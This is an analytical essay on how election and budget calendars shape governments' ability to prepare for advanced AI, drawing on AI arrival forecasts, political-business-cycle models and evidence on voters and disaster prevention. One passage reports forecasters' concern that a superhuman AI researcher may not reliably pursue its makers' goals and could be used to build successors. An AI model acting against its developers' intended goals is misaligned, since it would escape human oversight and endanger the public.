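# Electoral cycles and the governance of technologies that may arrive within one term

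## Election calendars, budget calendars and the arrival of advanced AI

An electoral cycle is the time between one election and the next, which is four or five years in most democracies. Legislatures and treasuries work on shorter calendars within it. Each US Congress lasts two years and funds many agencies one year at a time. The risks governments manage follow other timetables. Sea walls can take decades to plan and build, a new virus can appear at any time, and a technology can become dangerous while a legislature is still holding hearings about it.

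Critics often accuse elected governments of short-termism, meaning that they give later costs and benefits less weight than the public interest warrants. For instance, a government may put off prevention because the benefit would go to its successor. Artificial intelligence poses a different problem. Some forecasters expect AI systems to surpass the best human experts before the next US presidential election, in November 2028. If they are right, the politicians now in office will make, or fail to make, the decisions that matter, and later governments may have little left to decide. Other forecasters expect comparable systems around the middle of the century, five or six presidential terms from now.

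### Terms, windows and lead times

A *term* is the time between one general or presidential election and the next, in which one government holds office. *Arrival* is the date at which a technology gains the ability that makes it dangerous. A forecast of AI's arrival means little unless it names that ability. The *decision window* is the period in which a government's choice can still change the outcome. *Lead time* is the time from deciding on a safeguard to having it work, including passing the law, writing the rules, hiring the staff and enforcing the rules.

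For a safeguard to work on the day a dangerous AI ability arrives, the government must decide on it at least one lead time earlier, where the lead time is how long the safeguard takes to set up. Suppose a licensing system for large AI developers takes eighteen months. If the ability arrives in December 2027, the government had to decide by June 2026, which has passed. If it arrives in the middle of 2031, the deadline is the end of 2029, in the first year of the next presidency. The government could issue an emergency order with a three-month lead time as late as September 2027 and still be ready for a December 2027 arrival. Each safeguard therefore has its own deadline, and a government can gain time by shortening the lead time or delaying the ability's arrival.

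### The calendars

| Date | Event | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 October 2026 | US fiscal year 2027 begins | A new year of federal spending |
| 3 November 2026 | US midterm elections | Voters choose the whole House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate |
| January 2027 | New US Congress meets | Bills left over from the old Congress die, and sponsors must start again |
| 1 October 2027 | US fiscal year 2028 begins | First full budget year for which the new Congress sets the money |
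| 7 November 2028 | US presidential election | Voters also choose another Congress |
| 20 January 2029 | Presidential inauguration | A new term of office begins, 74 days after the vote |
| June 2029 | European Parliament election | A new European Commission follows some months later |
| August 2029 at the latest | UK general election | The prime minister can call it earlier |
| 1 October 2029 | US fiscal year 2030 begins | First full budget year that the next president plans from the start |

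The American calendar is the most rigid of the three. No president can bring an election forward, and the midterms can change the balance of power halfway through a presidential term. Democrats won the midterms in November 2026, so President Trump, a Republican, will have to work with a Congress of the other party. A British government with a majority can usually legislate until it chooses to call an election. In the European Union, the Commission, which alone can propose most laws, takes office after the Parliament's election, so the next Commission's first proposals are unlikely before the end of 2029.

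Budgets follow a different calendar from elections. The US Congress normally sets up a programme through one law, an *authorisation*, and funds it through another, an *appropriation*, which usually lasts one year. Congress could therefore create an AI inspectorate in March 2027 and leave it without a regular budget until October. A new president faces the same lag, so whoever takes office in January 2029 will inherit a budget year that began the previous October and will wait until October 2029 for one of their own. Congress can approve extra money in the meantime, but that takes another vote.

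### The forecasts

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a research group whose 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, described very rapid AI progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027. A company has one when it would rather do its research with only its AIs than with only the best human researchers in the world. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

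Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR thinks that the AI company Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guesses that AI itself accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues translate this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model gave a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance of happening by November. They then projected when the milestone would be reached. Extending the recent growth in AI "research taste", roughly the skill of choosing good experiments, in a straight line gives July or September 2027. Projecting the growth in staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gives the middle of 2028. The group's full model, restricted to runs that match METR's figure, gives a median of February 2027.

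The spread is narrow, but METR's estimate concerns one company, and METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. The forecasters also published quickly and warn that they may have made modelling errors, though they doubt any would overturn the main conclusion.

Sentinel, a forecasting group, uses a more demanding threshold, an AI system "much better than the best human at every cognitive task". Earlier in 2026 its five forecasters gave median dates of 2030, 2030, 2031, 2038 and 2050, so the middle forecast was 2031. The forecaster who expected it soonest gave a 10% chance by October 2027, while the most sceptical forecaster's range extended to "never". In November 2026 the news site Nextgov/FCW reported that Sentinel had moved its date to about 2028.

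A larger panel gave much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey of AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in predicting world events). Respondents considered a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

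| Forecaster | Ability | Date | US presidential term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Replaces the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027 | Current |
| Lifland and colleagues | Beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 | Current |
| Sentinel, earlier in 2026 | Far better than the best human at every cognitive task | Median 2031 | 2029–2033 |
| Sentinel, November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028 | Current |
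| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Beats 90th-percentile professionals at non-physical work, at limited cost | Median 2047, if before 2100 | 2045–2049 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Same | Median 2050, if before 2100 | 2049–2053 |

Any arrival in 2027 or 2028 would also fall inside the current British and European terms, which run to the middle of 2029.

Differences of definition explain part of the gap. A laboratory could have a superhuman AI researcher for internal use years before anyone sells a system that meets the panel's test on price and breadth, and the panel's date also depends on when a majority of its members would agree that the test has been met. But definitions cannot explain the whole gap, which is more than twenty years, and the two groups also disagree about how soon AI will advance. The AI Futures Project gives a substantial chance before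 2028 to AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks, which is, if anything, a higher standard of skill than the panel's.

The panel's dates are probably too late. The median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. On 8 May, months after the panel's members had answered but before the survey had closed, METR put one of Anthropic's models at three hours and six minutes. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared a range of forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most. Experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Eighteen months of results cannot show whether a forecast for 2050 is right, but they weaken the case for relying on the panel alone.

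The AI Futures Project has erred in the other direction. In February Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In April *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported little change, and Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, still gave only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. By November the whole group thought 2027 likely. Their central expectation had moved by about a year in under three months, far less time than Congress spends on one annual budget. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists other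 people who revised their dates after METR's report, as well as many sceptics.

Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown in AI development. Sentinel's earlier question also excluded slowdowns by governments or companies, as well as catastrophes. A government that slowed development could therefore make these early forecasts wrong.

A government can have reason to prepare even if it thinks the early dates are unlikely. Even the cautious panel's answers imply roughly a 20% chance of arrival by 2039 (80% multiplied by 25%). If the chance of arrival before January 2029 is only one in twenty, responsibility for that risk still falls wholly on the people now in office, because nobody else will hold power in time. If arrival comes in 2030 or 2031, work on any safeguard with a long lead time has to start in the current term or in the first months of the next. Early action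 also has drawbacks, since lawmakers may write rules for systems they have not seen, and firms may have to follow those rules for years without any benefit. These drawbacks are a good reason to favor safeguards that cost little to hold in reserve, but a weaker reason to wait until the forecasters agree, which may not happen until after arrival.

### Four timing problems

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) sorts risks into three time frames: the current year, the years to 2028 and the years to 2036. Timing matters, but two risks in the same time frame can require quite different responses from a government.

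Most of the harm from climate change comes after a government's term ends. A government that cuts emissions pays now, while much of the benefit goes to people who will vote in elections decades away. The main difficulty is keeping a long series of governments on one course, not a lack of awareness. In a 2026 United Nations survey of 1,300 stakeholders in 155 countries, inaction on climate change ranked as the most important of 28 risks.

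No one knows when the next pandemic will come, so *preparedness*, meaning spending or rules put in place before a disaster to prevent it or limit its harm, may prove useful next month or not for thirty years. In most terms of office it will look like waste. Meanwhile, attention fades. Six years after Covid-19, the same United Nations survey found that the perceived importance of biological risks and new pandemics had fallen more than that of any other risk, although the passing of one pandemic does not make the next less likely.

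Cyber attacks do continuous harm, so every government suffers them during its own term and has a clearer motive to act on them than on climate change. Governments need to avoid gaps in legal powers or funding, because even a few weeks without either leaves defenders exposed while attacks continue.

Governments may have only one term to decide how to govern advanced AI. *Before AGI arrives* (Sucha, 2025) argues that democracies have three to five years, from 2025 to 2030, to set up effective governance before AI might match or surpass human abilities in general. Lifland and colleagues think there is much less time. They believe that companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher reliably pursue the goals its makers intend, and that using an unreliable one to build its own successors would leave everyone in an extremely bad position. If they are right, governments would have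 to act before such a system arrives. After a flood, a government that neglected the levees can still send boats and money, and voters can replace it with one that builds them higher, but with advanced AI there might be no comparable second chance.

That claim depends on how fast AI would improve once it did its own research, and on whether people could reverse the damage. Someone who expects slow, visible progress would see AI as closer to cyber security, with a steady run of incidents that legislatures can learn from. AI also shares features with the older problems, since its date of arrival is unknown and criminals can misuse today's systems every day. The older cases therefore offer evidence, but not all of it applies to AI. A country can miss a climate target for the first few years and catch up over the following twenty, whereas an AI safeguard that needs two parliaments to take effect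 may be useless if the window for action lasts for only one.

### Four tests

Governments have tried several ways to limit the influence of election and budget calendars. Some set long-term targets and appoint advisers to report on them. Some give an agency *insulation*, rules that keep elected politicians from controlling its decisions, such as fixed terms for its leaders or an income of its own. A *sunset clause* ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it, which forces a review but risks a *lapse*, the expiry of the law because nobody renewed it in time. A *standing power* is an existing legal power that officials can use without a new vote. Lawmakers can tie it to a *trigger*, a condition set in advance that requires or permits a stated action once it is met.

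The later sections judge each of these designs for advanced AI by four tests:

1. Can it be in place before the decision window opens?
2. Can it act inside the window without a new vote?
3. Can it survive a change of government?
4. Can courts, legislators and voters hold it to account?

On the earliest forecasts, the first test rules out almost anything that the new Congress has yet to draft. The second matters most where the window is short. For the third, the relevant date in the United States is 20 January 2029. The fourth conflicts with the other three. An official who can act at once, without a vote, under a law that the next government cannot easily repeal holds the sort of power that elections exist to check, and that power will remain even if the forecasts turn out to be wrong.

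## Why an elected government may put off prevention

In 1975 the economist William Nordhaus published a formal model of an economy that rises and falls with the electoral calendar. Åkerman had already linked American economic cycles to presidential terms in 1947, and Downs had argued in 1957 that parties choose policies in order to win elections, rather than the reverse. Nordhaus added a mechanism, which economists call the *political business cycle*, and several writers on short-termism trace their argument back to it.

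### The political business cycle

Dubois (2016), in *Political Business Cycles 40 Years after Nordhaus*, reduces the model to two periods, with an election at the end of the second. A government can lower unemployment for a while by letting prices rise faster than people expect. Voters dislike both unemployment and inflation. They expect each period's inflation to match the last, and by polling day they have partly forgotten the first period. The government therefore tries to maximise

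V = V₁ / (1 + ρ) + V₂

where V₁ and V₂ measure how content voters are in each period and ρ is the rate at which they forget. In the second period the government lets inflation run above expectations, so unemployment falls just before the vote. To prepare for that boom it first pushes inflation down, which causes a recession early in the term. The more voters forget, the harsher the early recession it can afford. After the election inflation is high again and the cycle restarts.

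Early statistical tests of the theory gave mixed results, and its assumption that voters are forgetful was a weak point. Nordhaus (1989), in *Alternative Approaches to the Political Business Cycle*, explained that voters who looked ahead, forgot nothing and knew as much as the government would see through a pre-election boom, so no government would have a reason to create one. Later economists rebuilt the theory with rational voters who learn how competent a government is only after a delay. With such voters, a government still has a reason to spend visibly before the vote and hide the cost until afterwards.

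In Nordhaus's theory, a government enjoys the benefits of its policy before an election and leaves the burdens until afterwards. With prevention, the burdens usually come first, and a successor may get the benefit. But the theory also implies that governments take painful measures early in a term, when voters have the most time to forget them.

### Four proposed causes of short-termism

*The Conditionality of Political Short-Termism* (Ogami, 2024) groups the usual explanations for short-termism into four categories: electoral cycles, voters' preferences, interest groups, and the fact that future people cannot vote.

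According to the electoral-cycle argument, politicians who want to be re-elected prefer policies that bring benefits by the next election. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, gives a stark version of this argument, in which voters do not reward spending against a disaster fifty years away, so a rational leader always leaves the problem to a successor. The political theorist MacKenzie adds that the next government may drop whatever this one starts, which would discourage even a leader who cared about the distant future. Ogami finds MacKenzie's point plausible but not well supported by evidence, and reports mixed findings on whether a nearby election deters long-term policy.

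Scholars disagree about whether voters discount later benefits because they are impatient or because they doubt that a complicated policy will work or that the government will keep its promise. If a dangerous AI capability may arrive within two years, impatience is a minor obstacle because the benefit of prevention would come soon. Doubt would remain, especially while forecasters' predicted dates differ by more than twenty years.

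Interest groups resist policies that impose costs on them now for a wider benefit later, and fossil fuel companies' opposition to climate laws is the standard example. AI developers are in a similar position, since they would bear the cost of a licensing system from its first day.

Future people cannot vote, campaign or protest, so an elected government may neglect their interests. Rendall (2022), in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, applies this point to nuclear deterrence, which gives each generation status and perhaps protection from conventional war while most of the expected harm falls on later generations. If dangerous AI arrived early, this reason for neglect would be weaker because many of the people at risk can already vote, though any permanent damage would still fall mostly on future people.

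### A simple model of the motive to act

A small model, invented here as an illustration, gives a rough estimate of how much of the motive to prevent a disaster returns if the disaster may come before the next election.

Even a small, steady risk adds up. *Public policy towards catastrophe* (Posner, 2008) cites an estimate that New Orleans faced a 0.33% chance of flooding each year, or almost 10% over thirty years. Let F(t) be the chance that the dangerous ability has arrived by month t, counting from today. With a 2% chance of arrival each month, F(t) = 1 − 0.98ᵗ, so the chance of arrival within 24 months is about 38%.

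Let E be the number of months until the next election and λ the lead time of a safeguard. Suppose that the technology causes harm at once if it arrives before the safeguard is ready, that the harm is equally bad whenever it comes, and that the safeguard prevents all of it once ready.

A safeguard started today does nothing if the ability arrives before month λ, which happens with probability F(λ). It helps in every other case, so the public's interest in starting it is proportional to

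1 − F(λ)

Using 1 means assuming that the ability will arrive eventually. A smaller number suits anyone who doubts that or who gives less weight to harm in the distant future.

Now take a government that cares only about re-election. It counts harm only if the harm comes before polling day, which has probability F(E). The safeguard cannot prevent the part of that harm that comes before month λ. The government's motive is therefore proportional to

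F(E) − F(λ)

and falls to zero if the safeguard will not be ready by the election.

The table below uses a 2% monthly chance that the technology arrives and an election 24 months away, close to the 23 months between December 2026 and the 2028 US presidential election.

| Lead time λ | Government counts F(E) − F(λ) | Public counts 1 − F(λ) | Government's figure as a share of the public's |
|---|---|---|---|
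| 1 month | 36 points | 98 points | 37% |
| 6 months | 27 | 89 | 30% |
| 12 months | 17 | 78 | 22% |
| 18 months | 8 | 70 | 11% |
| 24 months | 0 | 62 | 0% |

These figures are percentage points of probability. Suppose that a safeguard would lose the government a tenth as many votes as the harm it would prevent, and reduce public welfare by a tenth as much. The safeguard is then worth adopting only if its figure is above 10. The public would want every safeguard in the table, since the lowest figure for the public is 62. The government would issue a one-month emergency order (36) but turn down an eighteen-month licensing system (8).

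An early arrival date does give the government some reason to act. The cautious expert panel gives a rough 20% chance of arrival by 2039, or about 0.15% a month if spread evenly. At that rate, the government would count less than one percentage point for the eighteen-month system, while the public would count 97. At 2% a month, the government would count 8 points and the public 70, which gives the government a real motive, though still a small fraction of the public's.

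Still faster arrival can weaken that motive. At 5% a month the government counts about 11 points for the eighteen-month system, but at 10% a month it counts only 7, because the ability will probably arrive before the system is ready. The public's figure also drops, to 15, at the higher rate. These figures assume a steady monthly risk for simplicity. If forecasters instead expected arrival in the late summer of 2028, an eighteen-month safeguard begun in December 2026 would be ready just in time, and the government would have a strong motive to start it.

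Long lead times weaken the motive again, and weaken it more as the term goes on. A president with a full four years ahead, facing the same 2% risk, would credit the eighteen-month system with about 32 points. Halfway through the term the figure is 8, and with eighteen months left it is zero. The public's figure stays at 70 until the ability arrives. Nordhaus's theory suggests that governments accept painful measures soon after an election. Lead time is a second reason why slow safeguards are most likely to start in the first year of a term.

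For a slower risk, a new term hardly helps. Rendall puts the yearly chance of nuclear war nearer to one in a hundred than one in a million. At 1% a year, a newly elected government considering an eighteen-month safeguard counts about 2 percentage points of prevented risk, while the public counts more than 98. Its successor faces the same figures four years later, so successive governments can reject a measure that would benefit the public, until the disaster happens.

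### Where the assumptions may fail

The model assumes that voters blame the incumbent for harm that comes before polling day, but after an AI disaster they might blame others, such as the company that built the system or a foreign government. The same problem arises with natural disasters in the United States, where, as *The Electoral Consequences of Natural Disasters* (2025) notes, several levels of government share responsibility for the response. If there is only an even chance that voters hold the government responsible, its 8 points become 4.

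Disasters can also change votes even when voters don't blame the government. *Learning about Voter Rationality* (2023) argues that rational voters learn something new about an incumbent from a shock, even one outside the incumbent's control, which alone can change their votes. A government that trusts its own crisis management might therefore fear a disaster less than the model implies, and even expect to gain from one.

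Some harms might leave no later election in which voters could punish anyone. A government that cares only about votes would have no electoral motive to prevent these harms, even though they are the worst of all. The danger ought to matter to politicians, since they and their families would be among the victims, but people who feel in danger do not reliably demand political action. Rendall cites American survey data from the 1980s implying that people put their own chance of dying in a nuclear attack at about one in three. Except for a few years in the middle of that decade, few named nuclear war as one of the country's most important problems. Wiener (2016), in *The tragedy of the uncommons*, argues that societies cannot learn to manage rare catastrophes by living through them, and that this is a better reason to act in advance than uncertainty is.

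Fast AI progress may also bring gains before polling day, such as economic growth, new medicines or a rising stock market. A safeguard that slows development would reduce those gains, and the short-lead safeguards that looked most attractive in the table would reduce them the most. An emergency order that takes effect in one month gives up 23 months of faster progress before the election, compared with six months for the eighteen-month licensing system. If the lost gains were worth another 30% of the harm, the order's total cost would rise from 10 to 40. The government would then reject the order, because it counts only 36 points in the order's favour.

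A government facing an election can benefit from delay even if the danger remains. If a slowdown moved arrival from September 2028 to January 2029, the incumbent would avoid blame before the vote, just as it would if the danger had gone away. The public would gain four months, which would help only if someone used them to prepare.

Finally, few politicians care only about re-election. Nordhaus compared that assumption to the idea that lawyers want only to win lawsuits, and proposed a model in which parties weigh both winning and the results of their policies. A government that gave 80% of its weight to re-election and 20% to the public interest would value the eighteen-month system at about 20 points instead of 8, enough to go ahead at a cost of 10. An even chance that the next government would scrap the system, which was MacKenzie's worry, would lower this to about 14, still above the cost.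 Even a modest concern for the public interest makes a large difference here because the public's stake is much bigger than the electoral one.

### Why rational voters may not reward prevention

A government would have much more reason to act if voters rewarded prevention at the polls, whether or not a disaster had occurred. Gailmard and Patty (2019), in *Preventing Prevention*, show why even fully rational voters may not do so. In their model, voters are certain that incumbents spend less on preventing disasters than is good for the public, yet they re-elect them at very high rates and would punish an incumbent who spent more.

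*Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?* (Hartmann 2023) models voters who can see the prevention measures, whether a disaster happens and what relief follows. They cannot see how likely the disaster was beforehand, or whether the politician is corrupt, in the sense of profiting privately from prevention spending. Corrupt politicians would spend on prevention even when the public gained nothing from it, so heavy spending looks suspicious, which gives an elected government a reason to put off prevention.

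Suppose, for illustration, that one politician in five is corrupt and always spends, while honest politicians spend only when they see a serious danger, which is 30% of the time. Out of 100 politicians, 20 corrupt and 24 honest ones spend. A voter who sees an incumbent spend should therefore put the chance of corruption at 20 in 44, or about 45%. The chance is only 20% for an untried challenger, so the voter prefers the challenger. Honest politicians can foresee this, which gives them a reason not to spend even when the danger is real. More patience among voters would not help, because voters who care about a flood in twenty years as much as one tomorrow can still be unable to tell a careful politician from a corrupt one.

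Researchers disagree about whether real voters reason this way. Hartmann's own experiment in Malawi found no sign that fear of corruption explained voters' doubts about preparedness, and *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) found strong support for prevention among Americans.

In Fishman and Klunover (2020), *To Act or not to Act?*, voters try to judge the incumbent's competence, rather than her corruption, from her policy. A competent incumbent knows the true chance of disaster, p, while an incompetent one knows only its average. If the incumbent does nothing and disaster strikes, she loses office. If she acts, voters may never learn whether she needed to. For example, a floodgate that holds back all the water leaves no sign of how high the flood would have been. Let y be the probability that nobody learns whether she needed to act, given that she did.

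Take voters who judge only whether the policy looks right in hindsight. An incumbent who does nothing survives with probability 1 − p. One who acts loses only if there was no danger and the public finds out, so she survives with probability 1 − (1 − p)(1 − y). Acting is the safer choice for her when

p > (1 − y) / (2 − y)

If the truth never comes out, she should act against any danger at all, but if it always comes out, she should act only when disaster is more likely than not.

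More sophisticated voters, who also use a decision to judge the incumbent's competence, get worse policy. If incompetent incumbents always acted and competent ones acted only when the danger was high, acting would be a sign of incompetence, and nobody who wanted to keep office would do it. If incompetent incumbents never acted, failing to act would be the sign, and everyone who wanted to keep office would act. In either case, both kinds of incumbent make the same choice regardless of the danger, and the competent one's knowledge goes unused.

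In Gailmard and Patty's model, voters suspect prevention that they cannot check, whereas the backward-looking voters in Fishman and Klunover's model give it the benefit of the doubt. Voters could react to AI policy in either way. They might suspect that a licensing system exists to protect the large companies that can afford to comply, or assume that officials have seen something alarming.

Publishing the evidence would reduce the suspicion. If independent testers showed that an AI model had a dangerous ability and that the safeguard had contained it, voters would know that the safeguard had been necessary. But officials would also know that the public would find out about a false alarm. In Fishman and Klunover's model, with a 20% chance of disaster and full disclosure, an incumbent keeps her job 80% of the time if she does nothing and only 20% of the time if she acts. She would have a strong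 reason to wait, even though a risk that large could easily justify a safeguard.

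## What voters reward and how politicians act as elections approach

The best-known evidence that voters neglect prevention comes from American disaster spending. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared election returns with data on natural disasters and government spending. Voters rewarded the president's party for delivering relief after a disaster, but not for investing in preparedness beforehand. The paper also estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevents about $15 of later damage. On these findings, a president who moved money from relief to preparedness would reduce future damage but could expect to lose votes.

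Federal spending also favors relief over prevention, although estimates of the ratio vary widely. Gilens and colleagues cite research that puts relief spending at two to fifteen times prevention spending. Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, put the ratio at about thirty to one for 1985 to 2010.

Election returns don't show what voters wanted. Voters may have cared little about preparedness, or distrusted it, as in Gailmard and Patty's model. They may also have wanted it but never heard that the government had paid for it, since relief follows an event that is already in the news and a reinforced levee does not. A politician who wants votes should drop prevention if voters don't care about it, but advertise it if they want it and haven't heard about it.

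### Public support for prevention

Gilens and colleagues surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021. They explained the difference between spending before a disaster and spending after one, warned that more spending might mean higher taxes, and asked which kind of spending the government should put first. Of the respondents, 69% chose prevention and 20% chose relief. Even among Trump voters, Republicans and people with little trust in government, a clear majority chose prevention.

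People often agree with an idea in a survey without caring much about it, so the researchers looked for signs that respondents held real opinions. Before mentioning prevention or relief, they asked what came to mind about spending on disasters. About 30% of respondents brought up prevention and 33% relief. Later everyone read nine reasons to put prevention first and ten reasons to put relief first, with half the sample reading each set first. On a scale from 0 to 1, support for putting prevention first averaged 0.80 among people who had so far read only the arguments for it, and 0.72 among those who had read both sets. The figures for relief were 0.61 and 0.55. Respondents found the pro-relief argument about misuse of prevention money less persuasive than several others, which is some evidence against the idea that fear of corruption holds back support for prevention.

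Each respondent also rated four imaginary governors running for re-election, two of whom had raised disaster spending by putting up taxes and cutting other programmes. Raising spending on prevention increased the share of people who would "definitely vote for" the governor by 9.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points for relief. On the full scale of answers, the gain from prevention was 3.3 times the gain from relief, whereas Healy and Malhotra found that voters in real elections rewarded relief more than prevention.

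Both results can be right. Everyone in the survey knew how the governor had spent the money and had little else to judge by. In a presidential election, voters have many other things to consider, and few could say what the government spent on flood defences. Gilens and colleagues limit their claim to cases in which voters can see prevention as easily as relief. They suggest that lack of information explains why prevention earns so few votes, but their surveys did not test this. A direct test might compare places where the local news covered a prevention project with similar places where it did not.

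Ballot measures come closer to real behaviour because people have the proposal in front of them when they vote. The researchers found 12 state measures devoted to natural-disaster preparedness between 1990 and 2022. State legislatures put eleven of these to voters at general elections, and voters approved nine (82%), compared with 75% of all such referendums in a similar period. One more defeat would have brought the rate down to 73%. This suggests that prevention is about as popular as other things legislatures ask voters to approve. Some of the votes also followed a disaster, when supporters would have expected to do well.

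The researchers could find a statewide pre-election poll for only one of the 12 measures, a 2006 California flood-prevention bond. Among likely voters who had an opinion, 59.6% supported the bond, and 64.3% of voters then approved it. The poll was a fair guide to the result, though it slightly understated support.

Bechtel and Mannino asked 2,618 Americans to divide an imaginary $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. The median respondent gave 48% to preparedness. Bechtel and Mannino emphasise that this is less than half, while Gilens and colleagues emphasise that it is a far larger share than the government gives it. If relief got thirty times as much as preparedness, preparedness would get about $3 million of the $100 million. The second reading seems more useful to a politician, who has to decide whether to spend more on preparedness than now, rather than whether to split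 the money evenly.

Bechtel and Mannino also tested whether information changes people's minds. A randomly chosen third of the sample read that, according to experts, more investment in preparedness could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. They gave preparedness about $5 million more than the $44 million average among people who had read nothing extra. The effect was modest and similar for supporters of different parties. Even after reading the experts' estimate, people still set aside half the money for relief. That choice doesn't necessarily reflect confusion, since a voter can believe that the government owes help to people whose homes have flooded, whatever the return on levees.

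Bechtel and Mannino found no clear link between living through a disaster and how much people would spend on preparedness, whether exposure was measured by what respondents reported or by the injuries and economic damage recorded in respondents' counties. A serious AI accident might therefore do less to build support for prevention than many people expect. Gilens and colleagues found that support for more spending on prevention fell by 6.6 points between 2021 and 2023, as Covid-19 dropped out of the news. That was about twice the fall for relief, although most people still put prevention first.

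Politicians may not know what their voters want. In 2022 Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor compared the views of voters with those of state legislators. According to a policy brief on their work, the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, voters wanted more money for both preparedness and relief. Legislators typically thought the public cared more about relief, and were themselves more willing to spend on it. The brief also gives a wider range for the damage avoided per dollar spent on preparedness, from $4 to $15.

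Anderson and her co-authors told the voters they surveyed what their state spent, what the average state spent and how much damage past disasters had done. Gilens and colleagues report that these voters thought their state should spend about six times as much on preparedness and about six times as much on relief. That would give a legislator with a fixed budget little guidance on which to choose. But the legislators' mistake could sustain itself. If they expect no credit for prevention, they have no reason to publicise it. Voters then don't hear about it and don't reward it, so the legislators seem to have been right when the next election comes.

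### A choice between two bridges

Sheffer, Loewen and Lucas (2023), in *Long-term policymaking and politicians' beliefs about voters*, tested whether politicians think less about the future as an election approaches. Between 2020 and 2022 they surveyed more than 1,500 elected local politicians in Canada about an imaginary bridge in very poor condition. Plan A was to patch it up within a few months, which would keep it open for another ten years. Plan B was to replace it with a bridge that would last at least sixty years, but construction would take five years and cause traffic jams throughout.

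The 2021 and 2022 surveys described the jams and the public's frustration more vividly than the 2020 survey had. Because 629 politicians answered both versions, the researchers could see how the same person reacted to worse short-term disruption. They could also compare politicians who had more or less time left before an election, since Canadian provinces hold municipal elections on different dates.

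Closeness to the next election had no detectable effect on the choice, but the politicians' beliefs about voters did predict it. Asked in 2022 whether voters focus on the short or the long term, 48% of the politicians leaned towards the short term, 35% leaned towards the long term and 17% took the middle position. Politicians who thought that voters look far ahead were significantly more willing to build the new bridge. The more vivid description of the traffic jams mostly affected those who thought that voters are impatient.

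The result on timing is weaker evidence against the electoral-cycle argument than it looks. The new bridge always opened after the next election, however distant that election was, so in the simple model of the previous section, a politician who cared only about votes would have had no motive to build it at any point in the term. Work also had to begin immediately under either plan, so councillors could not choose to do nothing, which is what governments usually do when they neglect prevention. Finally, councillors do not lose votes over their answers to a survey.

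The result on beliefs has a different weakness, because politicians who like long-term projects may assume that voters do too. But if beliefs about voters do shape decisions, correcting the mistake that Anderson and her co-authors found among state legislators could change policy without changing the electoral calendar.

### Lockdowns before elections

The Covid-19 pandemic forced governments at different points in their terms to make decisions within weeks. Because nobody had scheduled elections with the virus in mind, researchers could compare governments that faced a vote soon with those that did not. Most researchers measured policy with a University of Oxford index that scores restrictions from 0 (none) to 100 (the strictest).

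Murray, Parker and Wong (2020), in *Election Politics and Health Policy during the COVID-19 Pandemic*, worked out what a leader should do who cares only about the state of the economy on polling day. They write output per person at time t as

yₜ = f(l − sₜ)(1 − hₜ)

where l is the available labour, sₜ is the number of people too sick to work and hₜ is the share of output that the lockdown shuts down. Output falls as more people become sick. A lockdown raises h at once, but it reduces sickness only gradually, by slowing the spread of the disease. At first, then, a country without a lockdown has the stronger economy. Later, when an unchecked epidemic would be near its peak, the country with the lockdown is ahead because more of its people can work. Later still, the unchecked epidemic has burned itself out while the other country still has both infections and restrictions, so the country without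 a lockdown leads again.

A leader should therefore prefer loose rules if the election falls in the early or late period, and strict rules if it falls in the middle period. Murray and colleagues trust the prediction for the early period most. The prediction for the late period is less certain because, for example, a leader who expects a vaccine might want a strict lockdown even if the election is distant.

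Their data on 186 countries fit that early prediction. In the 23 countries that had scheduled a presidential or prime ministerial election within six months of their first case, the index averaged 48.3 over those six months, compared with 62.8 in the rest. Murray and colleagues estimate that restrictions were 23% looser in countries with an election within six months and 34% looser in the ten countries with one within three months. Belarus, one of the 23, imposed almost no restrictions and scored 8.9, but without it the group's average would still have been only about 50. The inclusion of Syria and Iran is a more serious problem. Rulers there had much less to fear from voters than a democratic government does, so fear of losing an election cannot explain the whole gap.

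In an interview with Méndez Beck in *COVID-19 Governance Series*, the political economists Pulejo and Querubín described a sharper comparison. They averaged each country's COVID-19 restriction score from its first case until 29 May 2020. Governments with an election coming sooner had looser restrictions, but only when no term limit barred the leader from running again. The gap came mainly from the measures that do the most economic damage, such as closing workplaces. Any explanation other than electoral worry would have to explain why the pattern appeared only among leaders who could run again.

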